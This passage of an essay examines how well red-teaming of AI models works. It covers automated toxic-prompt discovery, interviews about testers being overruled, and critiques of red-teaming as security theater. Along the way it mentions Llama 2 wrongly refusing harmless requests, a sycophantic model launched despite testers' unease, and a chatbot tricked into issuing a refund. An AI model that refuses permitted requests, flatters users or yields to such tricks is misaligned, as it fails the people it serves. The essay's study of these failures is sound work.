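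Automated testing also found failures that a standard benchmark missed. A 7-billion-parameter chat model had produced no toxic answers on the benchmark, but *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used a program that searched for new kinds of attack and found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from it. Some of these answers may have been fairly mild. One published example describes a Chinese cook as someone without a personal life, which is insulting but unlikely to put anyone in danger.

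Llama 2 also shows how much a rate depends on the choice of prompts. Meta found that the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". *Llama We Doing This Again?* dismisses the 0.05% figure as clearly false. The figure may have been accurate for Meta's test prompts but far too low for what the public typed.

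### When findings come too late

Finding a flaw achieves little if the company won't change the product. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China, 11 described red-teaming that began after the software had been built, and four said it took place just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design may take weeks and make the team miss its deadline.

One outsourced red-teamer tested weather-prediction software. His team got the system to invent weather disasters, which managers at first thought might be funny enough to use in marketing. The testers then gained access to the systems behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defending engineers could not fix this because the weakness was in the system's basic design. According to the tester, the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

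Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. People in that position may find it hard to insist that senior colleagues redesign a product.

Some companies also limited what testers could look for. A social media company gave each of its four testers a different list of keywords to monitor. A specialist who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Testing from a list may satisfy a regulator, but it won't reveal harmful answers that contain none of the listed terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant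 in its industry, because regulators would probably target the least compliant company.

Earlier testing would make some of these conflicts less likely. If the shop's testers see the plan for the returns chatbot before anyone builds it, they can ask why the language model should be able to choose where a refund goes. At that stage, an engineer can change the plan in an afternoon. A week before launch, the same change may require new refund software, and the manager who promised the launch date has a reason to call the risk acceptable.

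The interviews are better evidence of how such conflicts happen than of how often they happen. The participants all worked in China, where political censorship affects what companies test for, and only two were women. Their average age was 26, so senior staff were underrepresented. Five were university researchers, who may not face the same commercial pressures as company employees. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and other participants, and some of their counts cover only 15 of the 17 participants.

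They also heard mainly from testers. The managers might have said that the weather team exceeded its instructions or put a live service at risk, which is a reasonable concern after the incidents at Irregular and AISI. Stopping a test isn't always an attempt to hide its results. But the accounts fit Google's launch of Bard, where the reviewers who objected had no power to stop it.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

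Security theatre makes people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies and governments offer it as the answer to every worry about AI. They examined six exercises involving models such as GPT-4, Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat, along with a large body of research and comments the public sent to the US government.

A study of six red-teaming exercises found little agreement about what red-teaming was for, what it should test, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the exercises. They usually disclosed the cost when they had hired crowds of online workers, but not when they had used experts. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model without revealing how many people had tested it, how expert they were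 or how long they had spent.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may be using red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to treating the public descriptions as proof of safety. They relied on reports and news stories about exercises from the early years of chatbots, so their findings don't show how well companies test today. Developers now publish more about some tests, but the large gaps in Microsoft's and Salesforce's accounts suggest that the objection still holds.

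The practitioners' best reply is that red-teaming finds particular problems that other tests miss and gives developers the material to fix them. Anthropic argues that AI systems fail in strange and unpredictable ways, so developers need testing that can adapt as it goes, as well as fixed benchmarks. It adds that developers can use the attacks as data for making the next system safer. Meta did this with Llama 2. On this view, a tester who gets an £80 gift card out of the returns chatbot has done something useful, even if nobody can calculate how much of the chatbot's behaviour the tests covered, because the shop can block that trick before a thief uses it.

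This is good evidence that red-teaming achieves something. It doesn't answer Feffer and colleagues' main complaint, because a company can fix every flaw its testers find and still not know how many remain. Finding and fixing 40 flaws is good evidence that the product is safer than it was, but weak evidence that it is safe. In the capture-recapture example, most of the flaws would still be there after those 40 were fixed.

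Majumdar and colleagues (2025) complain instead that companies test too little of what could go wrong. They want red-teamers to examine the whole system and the organisation behind it, from the first proposal to the product's retirement. At the start, testers would ask whether the task needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Later they would look at the data, the suppliers, how the company monitors the product after launch, and whether its staff have incentives to ignore problems.

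At the shop, this kind of review might reveal that managers earn a bonus if the chatbot launches before Christmas, or that nobody has the job of reading complaints about it. Hostile prompts would not expose either problem. Several of the worst failures in the documented cases began outside the model. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and OpenAI had no rule that allowed testers' unease about a sycophantic model to block its launch.

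However, Majumdar and colleagues offer a proposal rather than a trial, and they don't show that companies which review their whole organisation release safer products. They also acknowledge that the work would be hard to coordinate, that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that some of the necessary tools don't exist yet. A wider definition could also make the first complaint worse. If red-teaming can mean anything from typing insults into a chatbot to reviewing managers' bonuses, the public learns even less from a company's announcement that it has done it.

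Feffer and colleagues suggest questions that would make such announcements easier to check. Before a test, the organisers would state which version they are testing, which risks they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they would report the time and money spent, what the testers found, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will know whether the fixes worked.

Few of the published cases come close to answering all of these, though Anthropic's account of its public classifier challenge answers more than most.
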